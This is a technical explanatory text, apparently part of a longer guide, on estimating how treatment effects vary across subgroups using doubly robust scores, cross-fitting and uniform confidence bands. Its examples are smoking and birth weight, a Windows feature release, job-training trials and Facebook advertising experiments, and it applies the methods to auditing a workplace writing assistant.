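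Most researchers expected smoking to reduce birth weight for mothers of every age, but they knew less about how the effect varies with age. Lee and colleagues mention that Walker, Tekin and Wallace had earlier compared teenage and adult mothers and found mixed evidence. Researchers cannot ethically randomise smoking in pregnancy, so no experiment can reveal the true curve. Agreement among the estimators is only weak evidence that they are right, because they all assume unconfoundedness and adjust for similar covariates.

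### The same band in a small and a large sample

The smaller sample contains 3,754 white, non-Hispanic mothers from Pennsylvania. The adjustment covariates are the mother's age, education and alcohol use, the timing and number of her prenatal visits, whether this was her first baby, and whether she had lost a newborn before. Lee and colleagues used linear outcome models and a logit propensity score, and added age squared and the product of age with each other covariate.

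The estimated effect was close to zero for the youngest mothers, became more negative up to about age 25 and then levelled off. The band was wide at both ends of the age range, which ran from 15 to 35, so the estimate near zero is not good evidence that smoking hardly affects the babies of teenagers. Between ages 20 and 30, both this band and the much wider Gumbel band lay entirely below zero, which is strong evidence of harm at those ages.

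The pointwise intervals made the effect appear to depend on age. The uniform band did not confirm this, because a flat line at the average effect barely fitted inside it. An auditor with only this sample should have reported that smoking reduces birth weight for mothers in their twenties, and that the sample was not enough to tell whether the effect varies with age.

The larger sample, from North Carolina, contains 433,558 white first-time mothers who gave birth between 1988 and 2002. In this sample the whole band lay below zero from age 15 to 35, so the near-zero effect for the youngest mothers in Pennsylvania was probably due to the small sample there. The effect grew stronger from about age 17 to 29, and a flat line no longer fitted within the band. The pointwise intervals in Pennsylvania had therefore shown signs of a real pattern, although that sample was too small to establish it.

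The North Carolina analysis also adjusted for diabetes in pregnancy, hypertension, amniocentesis and ultrasound examinations. To check whether these explained the different result, Lee and colleagues repeated it with only the covariates available in Pennsylvania, and the curve hardly changed. They conclude that the difference comes from sample size. The Pennsylvania band contained the entire North Carolina curve, which fits that explanation. But the samples also come from different states, and only the Pennsylvania data include later births.

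The North Carolina sample had about 115 times as many births, which would reduce the standard error of an average over the whole sample by a factor of about 11. For the curve, the standard error at each age falls by a factor of only about five, all else being equal, because the bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows.

Adjusting for some of the covariates may itself cause bias. A mother who gives birth early has fewer prenatal visits, and smoking can shorten a pregnancy. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same number of visits may therefore remove part of the harm the analysis is meant to measure. The same problem would arise in an audit of a writing assistant that adjusted for workload after the launch, because managers may by then have given users more to do. Workload before the launch is a safer covariate.

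### Weighting alone, and ages in whole years

Abrevaya, Hsu and Lieli studied the North Carolina records in 2015. They used only the propensity score, weighting each birth weight by the inverse of the probability of the mother's choice to smoke or not, and gave pointwise confidence intervals. According to Lee and colleagues, their estimates with bandwidths of 1.4 and 2.8 years showed almost no effect for young mothers and a large one for mothers aged 25 to 30. The doubly robust curve showed a much smaller difference between these ages.

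Abrevaya, Hsu and Lieli used smoothing bandwidths between 1.4 and 11.2 years, while Lee and colleagues used about 0.2. A bandwidth of 11.2 years is more than half the age range, so each estimate averages over mothers of very different ages. Lee and colleagues' doubly robust band was as narrow as the intervals at that bandwidth, even though it used far less smoothing and held for all ages at once. Lee and colleagues suggest that their score is more efficient than weighting alone, as it was in their simulations.

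Bandwidth does not explain the whole disagreement. In *Estimation of Conditional Average Treatment Effects with High-Dimensional Data*, Fan, Hsu and colleagues (2019) also analysed the North Carolina births with a doubly robust score. They report that their estimates would differ from those of Abrevaya, Hsu and Lieli even if they chose the bandwidth the same way.

The records also give age only in whole years, but the theory behind the band needs a continuous variable. Fan and colleagues therefore add a random number between −1 and 1 to each mother's age, and they get similar results with numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. This noise contains no information about the mothers. With the narrower noise, the 20-year-olds are spread evenly between 19.5 and 20.5, so the true curve becomes a staircase with one step per year, which violates the theory's smoothness assumption.

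Averaging the scores within each year of age would be simpler. Ages 15 to 35 give 21 averages, and a 95% guarantee for 21 independent estimates needs a critical value of 3.03. The continuous band needs 3.49 at a bandwidth of 0.2 years. Its standard error is also about 19% larger, because the kernel gives unequal weights to mothers of the same age. Together, these differences make the continuous band about 37% wider than a band built from the yearly averages. An auditor whose records contain years of service only as whole numbers could avoid the same extra width by averaging within each year.

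### Why small errors in both models nearly cancel

Lee, Okui and Whang's method needs a correct formula for either the propensity score or the outcome models. With dozens of covariates, an auditor may not trust any formula. Machine learning can search for one, but its predictions are biased by design. The lasso, for example, is a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many coefficients to zero. The penalty prevents the lasso from fitting noise, but it also shrinks the coefficients that matter.

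The doubly robust score tolerates such errors because of a property called orthogonality. Chernozhukov and Semenova (2017), in *Simultaneous Inference for Best Linear Predictor of the Conditional Average Treatment Effect*, define it with a derivative. Write η for the true propensity score and outcome models together, e for the error in the fitted ones, and r for a number that scales the error up or down. The score is orthogonal if

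d/dr E[ ψ(η + r·e) | X = x ] = 0 at r = 0

so the average score barely moves when the models move slightly away from the truth. Its bias grows with r² instead of r.

Suppose that 20% of a group of mothers smoke, and that the group's babies would average 3,100 grams if all the mothers smoked and 3,300 grams if none did, so the true effect of smoking is −200 grams. The propensity model estimates 22% instead of 20%, and both outcome models predict weights 50 grams too high. The next table shows the resulting estimates in large samples, both with these errors and with errors half as large.

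| Errors in the models | Propensity weights alone | Doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −200 | −200 |
| Half as big | −389 | −198.5 |
| As described | −566 | −194 |

Halving the errors roughly halves the bias from weighting, from 366 grams to 189, but it cuts the bias of the doubly robust score to about a quarter, from 5.8 grams to 1.5. (Rescaling the weights so that they sum to one within the group would remove the error from weighting in this simple example, though not in general.)

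Orthogonality also determines how accurate the machine learning must be. The bias is roughly the product of the errors in the propensity score and the outcome models, and it must be small compared with the standard error of the curve, which shrinks like 1/√(nh) for n people and a bandwidth of h. If both kinds of model are equally accurate, their errors must shrink faster than (nh)^(−1/4), and slightly faster than that for a band that holds at every x. Chernozhukov and Semenova give a simple sufficient condition, which is that each error shrinks somewhat faster than n^(−1/4). This is much slower than the n^(−1/2) rate for a model with a fixed formula.

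For the lasso, the typical error is of the order √(s · log p / n), where p is the number of available covariates and s is the number that matter. Suppose 20 of 792 covariates matter. With the 433,558 births in the North Carolina sample, this expression is about 0.02, well below n^(−1/4), which is 0.04. With the 3,754 births in the Pennsylvania sample, it is 0.19, above n^(−1/4), which is now 0.13. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theory gives the rate at which errors shrink but not the constants. Still, they suggest that a method that is safe in North Carolina could be unsafe in Pennsylvania.

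Because only the product of the two models' errors matters, an accurate model can compensate for a poor one. Fan and colleagues show that if the propensity score depends on only a few covariates, the outcome models can be much more complicated than the theory would otherwise allow. This could help an auditor who knows how a company assigned access to its assistant but knows little about what determines output.

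### Cross-fitting

A flexible model can also memorise the data. If an outcome model reproduces the birth weight of every baby it was fitted to, its prediction errors on those babies are all zero. The correction in the doubly robust score then disappears, leaving only the difference between two predictions, and the auditor has no protection if those predictions are wrong.

Cross-fitting solves this by scoring each person with models fitted to other people's data. Fan and colleagues split the mothers at random into four parts. They fit the propensity score and outcome models on three parts, use them to score the mothers in the fourth, and rotate the parts until every mother has a score. They recommend using four or five parts.

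Cross-fitting lets Fan and colleagues treat the fitted models as fixed when they analyse the scores, so they no longer need to limit how complicated those models can become. In their simulations, it also did somewhat better than using the full sample for both steps.

However, each model is fitted to fewer people, which can make it less accurate in a small audit. The split must also account for any dependence in the data. A model fitted to half of a team contains information about the other half, so each team should be kept within one part.

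### Turning the scores into a curve

Fan and colleagues keep the local linear regression of the original method. They run it separately on the scores in each of the four parts and average the four curves. Chernozhukov and Semenova instead regress all the scores on a set of basis functions, which are fixed functions of the subgroup variable:

ĝ(x) = β1·p1(x) + β2·p2(x) + … + βk·pk(x)

The simplest basis is 1, x and x², which gives a parabola. A more common choice is B-splines, which are smooth bumps that each cover one stretch of the range. We estimate the coefficients β by ordinary least squares, and the usual regression formulas give the standard error at each x.

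The number of basis functions plays the role of the bandwidth, since adding more lets the curve bend but also makes it noisier. With too few, the band is still valid for the best approximation those functions can give, but not necessarily for g(x). If smoking harmed only the babies of mothers under 17, a straight line fitted to all ages would spread that harm over the whole range. A narrow band could then cover the line but miss the true effect at 16. To cover g(x), the approximation error must shrink faster than the standard error as the sample grows, which usually means using more basis functions than would give the most accurate curve.

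### Critical values from random weights

The original method computes the critical value from a formula. The newer methods simulate it with a multiplier bootstrap. Fan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the curve and its standard error on a fine grid of ages.
2. Draw a random weight for every mother from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.
3. Estimate the curve again with these weights, leaving the propensity score and outcome models as they are.
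4. At each age, divide the difference between the new and the original curve by the standard error, and record the largest absolute value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The critical value for a 95% band is the number that 95% of the recorded values do not exceed.

The random weights imitate sampling variation. The auditor doesn't know how far the original curve is from the true one, but can observe how far each reweighted curve is from the original, and the two distances have nearly the same distribution in large samples. With only one age in the grid, the procedure gives a critical value of about 1.96, the same as the pointwise one. Refitting only the curve saves a lot of time because the lasso is the slow step.

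Chernozhukov and Semenova draw the weights from an exponential distribution. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, by Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), skips the refitting and applies random weights to each person's contribution to the error in the curve. The guide's free R package, interflex, draws both pointwise and uniform intervals.

Simulation is not clearly better than the formula. Lee and colleagues note that the errors of both approaches shrink at a polynomial rate, and that choosing between them would take a finer analysis. In the North Carolina sample, Fan and colleagues found that their band was visibly narrower than one from the original method.

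A simulated critical value doesn't account for smoothing bias, because the reweighted curves and the original are smoothed in the same way. Fan and colleagues undersmooth with the original method's exponent of 2/7. They don't use bias correction, partly because the scores they smooth are estimates. The band in Liu and colleagues' guide also extends a multiple of the standard error, with no allowance for bias. Armstrong and Kolesár object that such bands depend on an unstated limit on how sharply the curve can bend, so their objection also applies to both bands here.

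### North Carolina with 792 covariates

Fan and colleagues began with 45 covariates for 591,547 first-time mothers and estimated separate curves for white and black mothers. They added powers and products of the covariates, which brought the total to 792, and used the lasso to select among them. The selected covariates were similar to those Abrevaya, Hsu and Lieli had chosen by hand. The main additions were the father's education, which was used in both kinds of model, and the father's age, which was used in the propensity score.

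Among white mothers, smoking reduced birth weight by less than 180 grams up to age 18, by about 220 grams around 24 and by nearly 250 grams above 35. The whole confidence band was below zero. The 95% band showed that the effect became stronger between 16 and 24, but a constant effect of −185 grams fitted inside the 99% band. From 25 to 35, a constant effect fitted inside even the 90% band, so the further increase in the size of the estimated effect could be due to chance.

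For the 157,956 black mothers, the estimated effect was about −100 grams among the youngest and about −200 grams among the oldest. Fan and colleagues describe this curve as less steep than the one for white mothers, but their figures imply a larger change, 100 grams compared with 70.

They also present the age pattern as a disagreement with Lee and colleagues, but they mistakenly attribute the decline between ages 17 and 29 to Lee's Pennsylvania sample. That decline came from the North Carolina data, where the original band had already ruled out a constant effect. The two analyses agree on the main points, finding harm at every age and a stronger effect for mothers in their mid-twenties than for teenagers. One analysis used a short list of covariates and the other used the lasso to select from hundreds, so their agreement is reassuring about the choice of formulas, but it offers little reassurance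 about traits missing from the birth records.

The curve also does not show that age itself makes smoking more harmful. Fan and colleagues suggest that older mothers have smoked for longer, but their data do not include how long or how heavily anyone smoked. Liu and colleagues point out that such a curve describes how an effect differs between groups, not what would happen if someone moved from one group to another. If long-serving employees gain less from a writing assistant, for instance, it may be because they work on different documents.

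### A doubly robust estimate without a doubly robust interval

Baybutt and Navjeevan (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Inference for Conditional Average Treatment Effects with High-Dimensional Controls*, point out that the newer methods' orthogonality holds only if the propensity score and outcome models are both close to the truth. If one model has the wrong form, the estimate still converges to the right answer, but the confidence interval may not be valid.

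The reason is that the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. Suppose the outcome model is wrong by 50 grams whatever the number of births, n, while the propensity model is correctly specified and its error shrinks like n^(−1/4). The bias then also shrinks like n^(−1/4), so the estimate is consistent. But under the original method's bandwidth rule, the standard error shrinks faster, like n^(−5/14). A sample 100 times as large would therefore raise the ratio of bias to standard error by about 64%, making the interval less reliable.

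The original method avoids this problem in large samples if its models use fixed formulas and a limited number of covariates, because the error in its correct model then shrinks faster than the standard error of the curve. The objection applies to audits with so many covariates that the models need a penalty.

Baybutt and Navjeevan change how the models are fitted. They keep a logit propensity score and linear outcome models, but choose the coefficients so that small errors in them cancel even if one of the models has the wrong form. For the outcome with treatment and the basis function p_j, the coefficients γ of the propensity score minimise the average of

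p_j(X) · [ D · exp(−γ·Z) + (1 − D) · γ·Z ]

plus a lasso penalty. Without the penalty, the solution satisfies

average of p_j(X) · (D/π(Z) − 1) · Z = 0

This condition requires the smokers, after weighting, to have the same average covariates as all mothers in the part of the age range where p_j is large. A small change in the coefficients of the linear outcome model then has no effect on the average score. The outcome model is fitted to the smokers by least squares with weights p_j(X) · exp(−γ·Z), and these weights cancel the effect of small errors in γ.

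The balance that protects one coefficient of the curve does not protect the others, so each basis function needs its own propensity score and outcome model. The outcome without treatment needs a second set of these models. A curve with three basis functions therefore requires twelve fitted models.

Baybutt and Navjeevan compared this method with the standard approach of Chernozhukov and Semenova on 1,000 artificial datasets per setting, with 100 covariates. They estimated the average outcome with treatment, which is one of the two averages whose difference is the effect. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which the 95% uniform band contained the whole true curve.

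| Which models had the right form | Standard, 500 people | Separate fits, 500 people | Standard, 1,000 people | Separate fits, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Only the propensity score | 86 | 91 | 39 | 55 |
| Only the outcome model | 97 | 99 | 84 | 91 |

With one model wrong, the separate fits brought coverage closer to 95% in three of the four settings. The exception was a wrong propensity score with 500 people, where the standard band already covered the truth slightly more than 95% of the time. Even after the improvement, one 95% band held only 55% of the time, which is too low to be usable. A wrong outcome model was more harmful than a wrong propensity score, as in the simulations of the original method. In the worst setting, both methods' pointwise intervals at the centre of the range still covered the truth about 90% of the time, so the band must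 have failed mainly away from the centre.

Baybutt and Navjeevan were surprised that coverage fell as the sample grew, and they suspect they gave the software too few penalties to choose from. Their results fit that suspicion. When the outcome model was wrong, the squared bias of their own method rose from 0.03 with 500 people to 0.19 with 1,000, although it should have fallen. With 1,000 people and the propensity score wrong, the separate fits nearly eliminated the bias but increased the variance by more than half, and the total error was slightly larger than that of the standard method.

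The birth-weight estimates were similarly sensitive. Baybutt and Navjeevan used the file that the Pennsylvania sample came from. Both methods suggested that smoking does more harm at older ages, in line with the earlier studies. With the weakest of three lasso penalties, the new method estimated a slightly positive effect for very young mothers, though it was not statistically different from zero. The estimated average effect over all mothers was −295 grams with the strongest penalty, −293 with the middle one and −453 with the weakest. The choice of penalty thus changed the estimate by more than half, and the band for any one penalty doesn't include that uncertainty.

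They also removed the heaviest and lightest 3% of babies at each maternal age, separately for smokers and non-smokers. This stabilises the estimates, but it discards the very small babies who are the main reason for concern about smoking. An audit that dropped the users with the worst outcomes could hide harm in the same way.

### Choosing an estimator for the sample at hand

The guide by Liu and colleagues compares several ways of fitting the models in samples of different sizes. The true effect in every simulation is x², which is zero in the middle of the range and large at both ends. The simulations differ in how the other covariates influence the outcome and the treatment. The table summarises how well the doubly robust methods recovered the curve.

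| Influence of the other covariates | Lasso with smooth basis functions | Neural network | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Accurate with 1,000 people | Similar to the lasso with 1,000, with slightly wider intervals | Poor with 1,000, accurate with 10,000 |
| Smooth but strongly curved | Accurate with 1,000 | Noisy with 1,000, about as good as the lasso with 10,000 | Much better from about 3,000 |
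| Jumps and complicated interactions | Heavily biased even with 10,000 | Poor with 10,000 | Much better with 10,000 |

With 1,000 people and linear influences, the uniform band from boosted trees included zero almost everywhere, although the true effect was zero at only one point. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for evidence that the system makes no difference. The lasso gave a much more informative band on the same data.

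Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the lasso for small samples in which the outcome changes smoothly with the covariates. They recommend neural networks and tree-based methods only for larger samples with more complicated patterns, and advise choosing the settings of these methods by cross-validation. For a randomised experiment, they think a simpler kernel method is usually enough, because there is no need to adjust for self-selection.

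An auditor can check whether the lasso is too simple by measuring its prediction error on people it was not fitted to. In the simulations with jumps, this error hardly fell as the sample grew, while the error of the tree-based methods was much smaller. Such a pattern would be a good reason to switch to a tree-based method. In a company, jumps could come from rules, such as a policy that gives only senior staff the difficult documents.

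This advice has two limits. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the curves over repeated simulations but showed the uniform bands only for single datasets, so they didn't measure how often the bands cover the true curve. The simulated data had at most five covariates, including the subgroup variable, and an audit that adjusts for dozens may need considerably more people before a flexible method is worth using.

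## A software feature released both by experiment and by user choice

The birth-weight curves cannot be checked against an experiment. Software companies can run one on their own products by switching a feature on for randomly chosen users while other users choose it for themselves. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young, Ngatia and Dillon, 2026) uses such a release at Microsoft to test whether adjusting for covariates recovers the experimental result.

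### One feature, two samples

The feature was an addition to Windows that Microsoft has not identified. Users had been able to turn it on in the settings for some months, but few had. For the first two weeks of December 2022, Microsoft switched it on for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices that did not have it and withheld it from the rest. The observational sample covers 445,286 devices over the same two weeks, and users had already turned the feature on for 4.5% of them.

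Microsoft recorded the same covariates in both samples, including the time the device was in use, the time spent in each browser, past engagement, region, manufacturer, hardware and the main user's profile, such as gamer or developer. Among devices whose users opted in, 69% were in the most engaged category, compared with 45% of the others. The data do not include earlier values of the outcomes.

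Both outcomes measure device performance. The general outcome is continuous, with an average of about 4 and a standard deviation of 6.7. The targeted outcome, which the feature was meant to change, is yes-or-no, and it is "yes" for nearly 99% of devices without the feature. Microsoft disguised both outcomes before releasing the data, and a higher value isn't necessarily better, so outsiders can't tell whether the feature helped anyone.

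Young and colleagues compared five estimators: linear regression, separate outcome models for users and non-users, propensity weighting, matching on the propensity score, and the doubly robust score. To ensure overlap, they dropped devices with a propensity score below 0.026 or above 0.974. This removed 32% of the observational sample, and almost all of the dropped devices were without the feature.

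### The general outcome

The table gives the estimated effect on the general outcome, with standard errors in brackets.

| Estimate | All devices | Devices with good overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, simple difference | 0.433 (0.065) | 0.309 (0.082) |
| Experiment, adjusted for covariates | 0.205 (0.059) | 0.210 (0.077) |
| User choice, simple difference | 1.208 (0.057) | 0.552 (0.061) |
| User choice, doubly robust | 0.247 (0.061) | 0.206 (0.056) |

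Among devices with good overlap, the simple comparison of users and non-users gives more than twice the experimental effect, while the doubly robust estimate of 0.206 almost equals the adjusted benchmark of 0.210. The 95% intervals of all five estimators contain the benchmark for these devices, but only the doubly robust interval contains it when devices with poor overlap are included.

The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.095, so a bias half as large as the effect could easily have gone unnoticed despite their apparent match.

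Adjusting for covariates also cut the benchmark effect from 0.433 to 0.205, although it should hardly change the estimate in a randomised experiment. Devices that received the feature in the experiment were in use about 8% longer than the others, a difference of roughly eight standard errors, which is too large to be chance. Young and colleagues consider the groups balanced because almost every covariate differs by less than 0.1 standard deviations, but this common rule of thumb is too lenient for a sample this large. The feature itself may have changed how much people used their devices. The paper's text places the usage data before the experiment, but its list of variables describes them as covering "the 2-week period". If the data do come from the experiment, adjusting for them could remove part of the effect. The doubly robust estimate for all devices is about two standard errors below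 the unadjusted 0.433.

### Choices that changed the answer

The choice of prediction model mattered more than the choice among the five estimators. Young and colleagues preferred gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. When tuned, these explained about 13% of the variation in the general outcome on devices not used to fit them. Linear regression explained about 10%, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings explained only 6%.

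The doubly robust estimate was generally closer to the benchmark when the models predicted better, and with the worst models it was no closer than the simple difference. The default random forest gave an estimated effect of −55 with a standard error of 84, because its propensity scores produced extremely unstable weights. Boosted trees did nearly as well with default settings as with tuned ones, but Young and colleagues attribute this to coincidence. They recommend trying several models and keeping those that predict best, which an auditor can do without an experiment.

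Tuning and cross-fitting both split the data at random, so the estimate varies slightly from one split to another. Over 50 repetitions, this variation was considerably smaller than the standard error and smaller than the differences between kinds of model. Young and colleagues average the models from all 50 repetitions. In an audit, averaging also removes the temptation to pick the split with the most convenient result.

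### The targeted outcome

None of these precautions helped much with the targeted outcome. In the experiment, the feature lowered the probability of a positive result by about 43 percentage points. The best observational estimate was a drop of about 54 points, and all five estimators were barely better than the simple difference.

Young and colleagues suspect that the covariates miss something that affects both the decision to turn on the feature and the targeted outcome. The product team had collected a standard set of covariates that it uses in many analyses. These probably capture what drives general performance but not what drives one specialised measure. In support of this, the outcome model for devices with the feature predicted almost nothing. Given one device with a positive result and one without, it would rank them correctly only 54% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.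 (A standard sensitivity analysis gave no warning, since it rated this biased estimate as far more robust than the accurate one for the general outcome.)

Poor prediction is weak evidence of a missing covariate, because it would also occur if the outcome were mostly random. The two samples may also reflect different effects. The experimental devices had just received the feature without their users asking for it, while the other users had chosen it earlier and may have had it for months. They may have turned it on because it suited their devices especially well. Young and colleagues compared devices without the feature across the two samples and found no detectable difference in either outcome, but that check does not cover devices with the feature.

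An auditor who measures several outcomes therefore has to defend unconfoundedness separately for each. This may be hardest for the outcome the system is designed to change, because people who expect that change are the most likely to adopt the system.

### Effects on different kinds of device

Young and colleagues found no sign in either sample that the effect on the general outcome varied between devices. The effect on the targeted outcome did vary, so they could test subgroup estimates only for that outcome, where the estimate of the average effect was already wrong.

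They used the experiment to divide devices into groups by manufacturer, total usage and one hardware characteristic, and then used the observational sample to estimate the effect in each group. The table shows the groups with the largest and smallest effects, in percentage points.

| Group | Experiment | User choice | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect | −46.0 | −56.1 | −10.1 |
| Smallest effect | −22.6 | −41.4 | −18.8 |
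| Gap between the groups | 23.4 | 14.7 | |

The observational data rank the groups correctly, which Young and colleagues find encouraging. The ranking is enough for a company choosing which of its users to offer a costly feature, but not for an audit that has to report how large an effect is or whether any group is harmed.

The bias is nearly twice as large in one of these groups as in the other, so the observational data understate the gap between them by more than a third. Young and colleagues, however, describe the bias as the same in every group. Their paper doesn't give standard errors for the groups, so it is unclear how much of the difference in bias is due to chance.

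The auditor would not have detected the bias from a uniform band. In a group with 2,000 users, chance variation in their outcomes gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, which a critical value of 2.75 multiplies to a margin of about 3 points. Because the bias is 10 to 19 points, the band would be narrow but would almost certainly exclude the true effect in both groups.

### How much bias is acceptable

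Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, measured bias across 37 randomised trials of workforce training. For each trial, they kept the people assigned to training and replaced the control group with a prediction of what those people would have earned without it. The prediction came from tax records of American adults who had not taken part. They used double machine learning (cross-fitted doubly robust estimation with machine-learning models). They targeted the average effect among participants, whereas g(x) averages over users and non-users.

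The outcome was average annual earnings two to five years after enrolment. The observational and experimental estimates had a correlation of 0.93 across the trials. For Year Up United, which trains disadvantaged young adults and places them in internships, the observational estimate was $10,116 and the experimental estimate was $9,627.

To test whether the method was unbiased in every trial, Chetty and colleagues calculated

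W = Σ (observational estimate − experimental estimate)² / (variance of the difference)

If all the differences were due to chance, W would be around 37, the number of trials. It was so much larger that the test rejected unbiasedness with p < 0.001.

They argue that the size of the bias matters more than whether it is exactly zero. The typical difference between the two estimates, calculated as a root mean square, was $2,333. Part of this is chance error in the trials' control groups ($1,366) and in the predictions ($795). Removing both leaves the typical bias:

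√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717

With sampling error added back, the total error of an observational estimate is about $2,073. The trials' own estimates have a typical error of $2,126, all of it from chance. Chetty and colleagues consider an observational method good enough if its total error is similar to or smaller than that of randomised trials in the same field, and theirs meets this criterion. (Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.)

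Oddly, the criterion is easier to meet when the trials are noisy. If the trials had four times as many people, their typical error would fall to about $1,063, and the same observational method would fail. The estimate of the bias is also rough, with a standard error of $730. The criterion concerns the average over many programmes, so a method that meets it can still be badly wrong about one programme or one kind of participant.

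The bias depended heavily on the covariates. It was typically $10,603 with demographics alone, $3,822 with work history alone, and $1,717 with work history, demographics and place of residence together. In an audit of a writing assistant, the closest equivalent to work history would be several months of each employee's past output, and the Windows data included nothing comparable. Chetty and colleagues suggest that similar methods did worse on Facebook's advertising experiments because the researchers lacked the bidding information that determines who sees an ad.

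Many adults enrol in training just after losing a job, a sudden change that even a good work history did not capture. The model therefore predicted earnings that were too high for the year of enrolment, though its predictions for later years were close. A similar error could occur in the first weeks of an audit if employees adopt an assistant during a sudden rush of work.

### Bias that looks like a subgroup difference

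Chetty and colleagues also examined whether Year Up United had larger effects at sites that placed more participants in jobs in their target industry. A placement rate one standard deviation higher went with an extra $1,955 a year in estimated earnings gains. Some of that could be false if the bias also rises with the placement rate. For any characteristic X,

estimated change in effect per standard deviation of X = true change + r · s

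where s is the standard deviation of the bias and r is its correlation with X. Since r is at most 1, the false part is at most s. If the bias at these sites is like the bias in the trials, s is at most $1,717, so up to 88% of the $1,955 could be false. A method can therefore meet their criterion and still leave most of a subgroup difference in doubt.

As an extreme case, suppose that using the writing assistant raises any employee's output by two documents a month. Half of the 20,000 employees have under five years of service. In each half, 50% of employees are ambitious and finish four more documents a month than their colleagues, with or without the assistant. The records contain nothing about ambition. Among newer staff, 75% of the ambitious and 25% of the others use the assistant. Among long-serving staff, 25% of the ambitious and 75% of the others use it, because the ambitious ones trust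 their own methods.

| | Newer staff | Long-serving staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who are ambitious | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Non-users who are ambitious | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| True effect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bias | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Estimated effect | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 95% band for both groups | 3.8 to 4.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | |

(The band assumes that output has a standard deviation of four documents among users and among non-users in each group.)

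The audit would show the assistant greatly helping newer staff and having no effect on long-serving staff, although it helps both equally. The audit's estimate of the average effect is exactly right, so a company that compared it with the average from a randomised trial would find that the two agree.

Imbens and Xu (2024) found something similar with real data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. They re-examined a job-training experiment from the 1970s, replacing its control group with nearly 16,000 men from a national survey. Their doubly robust estimate of the average effect was close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. They also estimated the effect for men with each trained participant's characteristics. These estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the survey data, where more than a quarter were negative.

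Part of that spread is probably noise, because there were only 185 trained men and the estimates used ten covariates at once. A curve over age alone would average out much of that noise. Dropping men without good matches brought the two sets of estimates into rough agreement, though the range from the survey data was still wider.

### Checking a curve

An auditor can look for bias without an experiment by running a placebo test, which estimates the treatment's effect on something it cannot have changed. Imbens and Xu ran one on earnings in 1975, before the training, adjusting only for the remaining covariates. Every observational estimator gave a large negative "effect", even though several had estimated the later average effect well.

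An audit can run the same test for each subgroup. In the example above, the auditor would use output from the month before the launch, when the true effect is zero. The test would show an effect of +2 for newer staff and −2 for long-serving staff, while the average would still be zero. This test can detect only differences in how people would fare without the system. If people adopt the assistant because they expect to gain unusually much from it, their past output may look normal. That kind of selection is one possible explanation for the targeted outcome in the Windows data.

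Where an experiment exists, the auditor can compare the two curves directly. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the observational and experimental effects differ by at most a chosen tolerance in every subgroup. The smallest tolerance the test does not reject is a 95% confidence lower bound on the largest bias in any subgroup.

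They tried the test on data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. They treated 80% of the customers as an observational study and added different biases to twelve subgroups, so that the biases roughly cancelled on average. The largest bias was 60 and affected 12% of the observational study. A comparison of averages would detect almost no bias in such data, but the subgroup test rejected tolerances up to nearly 60. The test needed a flexible model of how the bias varies, because with a linear model it also rejected tolerances larger than the true bias. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) lists related methods, some of which automatically find the subgroups where a trial and an observational study disagree.

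De Bartolomeis and colleagues then compare the lower bound with the bias that would overturn the study's conclusion. In a study of hormone therapy and heart disease, a bias of 0.32 would have been enough to explain the apparent benefit for younger women close to menopause. The lower bound was 0.25, so they did not reject the conclusion. But the true bias could still be above 0.32, because a lower bound doesn't limit how large the bias can be.

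To rule out a large bias, an auditor needs an upper limit, which a uniform band around the difference between the two curves would provide. Its standard error at each x is

SE(x) = √( SE_observational(x)² + SE_experimental(x)² )

If each curve has a margin of 1.4 documents for newer staff, the difference has a margin of about 2.0. Even if the two estimates agreed exactly, the data would be compatible with a bias as large as the assistant's average effect.

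The comparison also covers only the kinds of people who took part in the experiment. Microsoft's experiment left out everyone who had already turned the feature on, so it could not directly measure the feature's effect on those users.

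## Facebook's experiments: what thousands of covariates do and do not correct

Windows users turned on Microsoft's feature themselves, but many people encounter an AI system because an algorithm showed it to them. An auditor then has to correct for the algorithm's selection as well as the users' own choices. Facebook uses an algorithm to select who sees its advertisements, and it has run enough experiments for researchers to compare adjusted estimates with randomised ones hundreds of times.

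### 663 advertising experiments

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 US experiments with about 7.9 billion user-experiment observations. (Two of the researchers were part-time Facebook employees, which gave them access to the data, and the third worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta.) In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, which could see the ad, and a control group, which could not. The median experiment lasted 30 days, and 77% of its test group saw the ad at least once.

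To imitate a campaign without an experiment, Gordon and colleagues set the control group aside and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including demographics, activity on Facebook, interests, past responses to the advertiser and Facebook's prediction of how each person would respond to the ad. They used double machine learning with neural networks for the propensity score and the outcome models. For comparison, they tried an older method that groups people by propensity score alone.

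They report results as lift, which is the ad's effect on the people who saw it divided by the rate at which those people would have acted without seeing it. The table gives the median lifts.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
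| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

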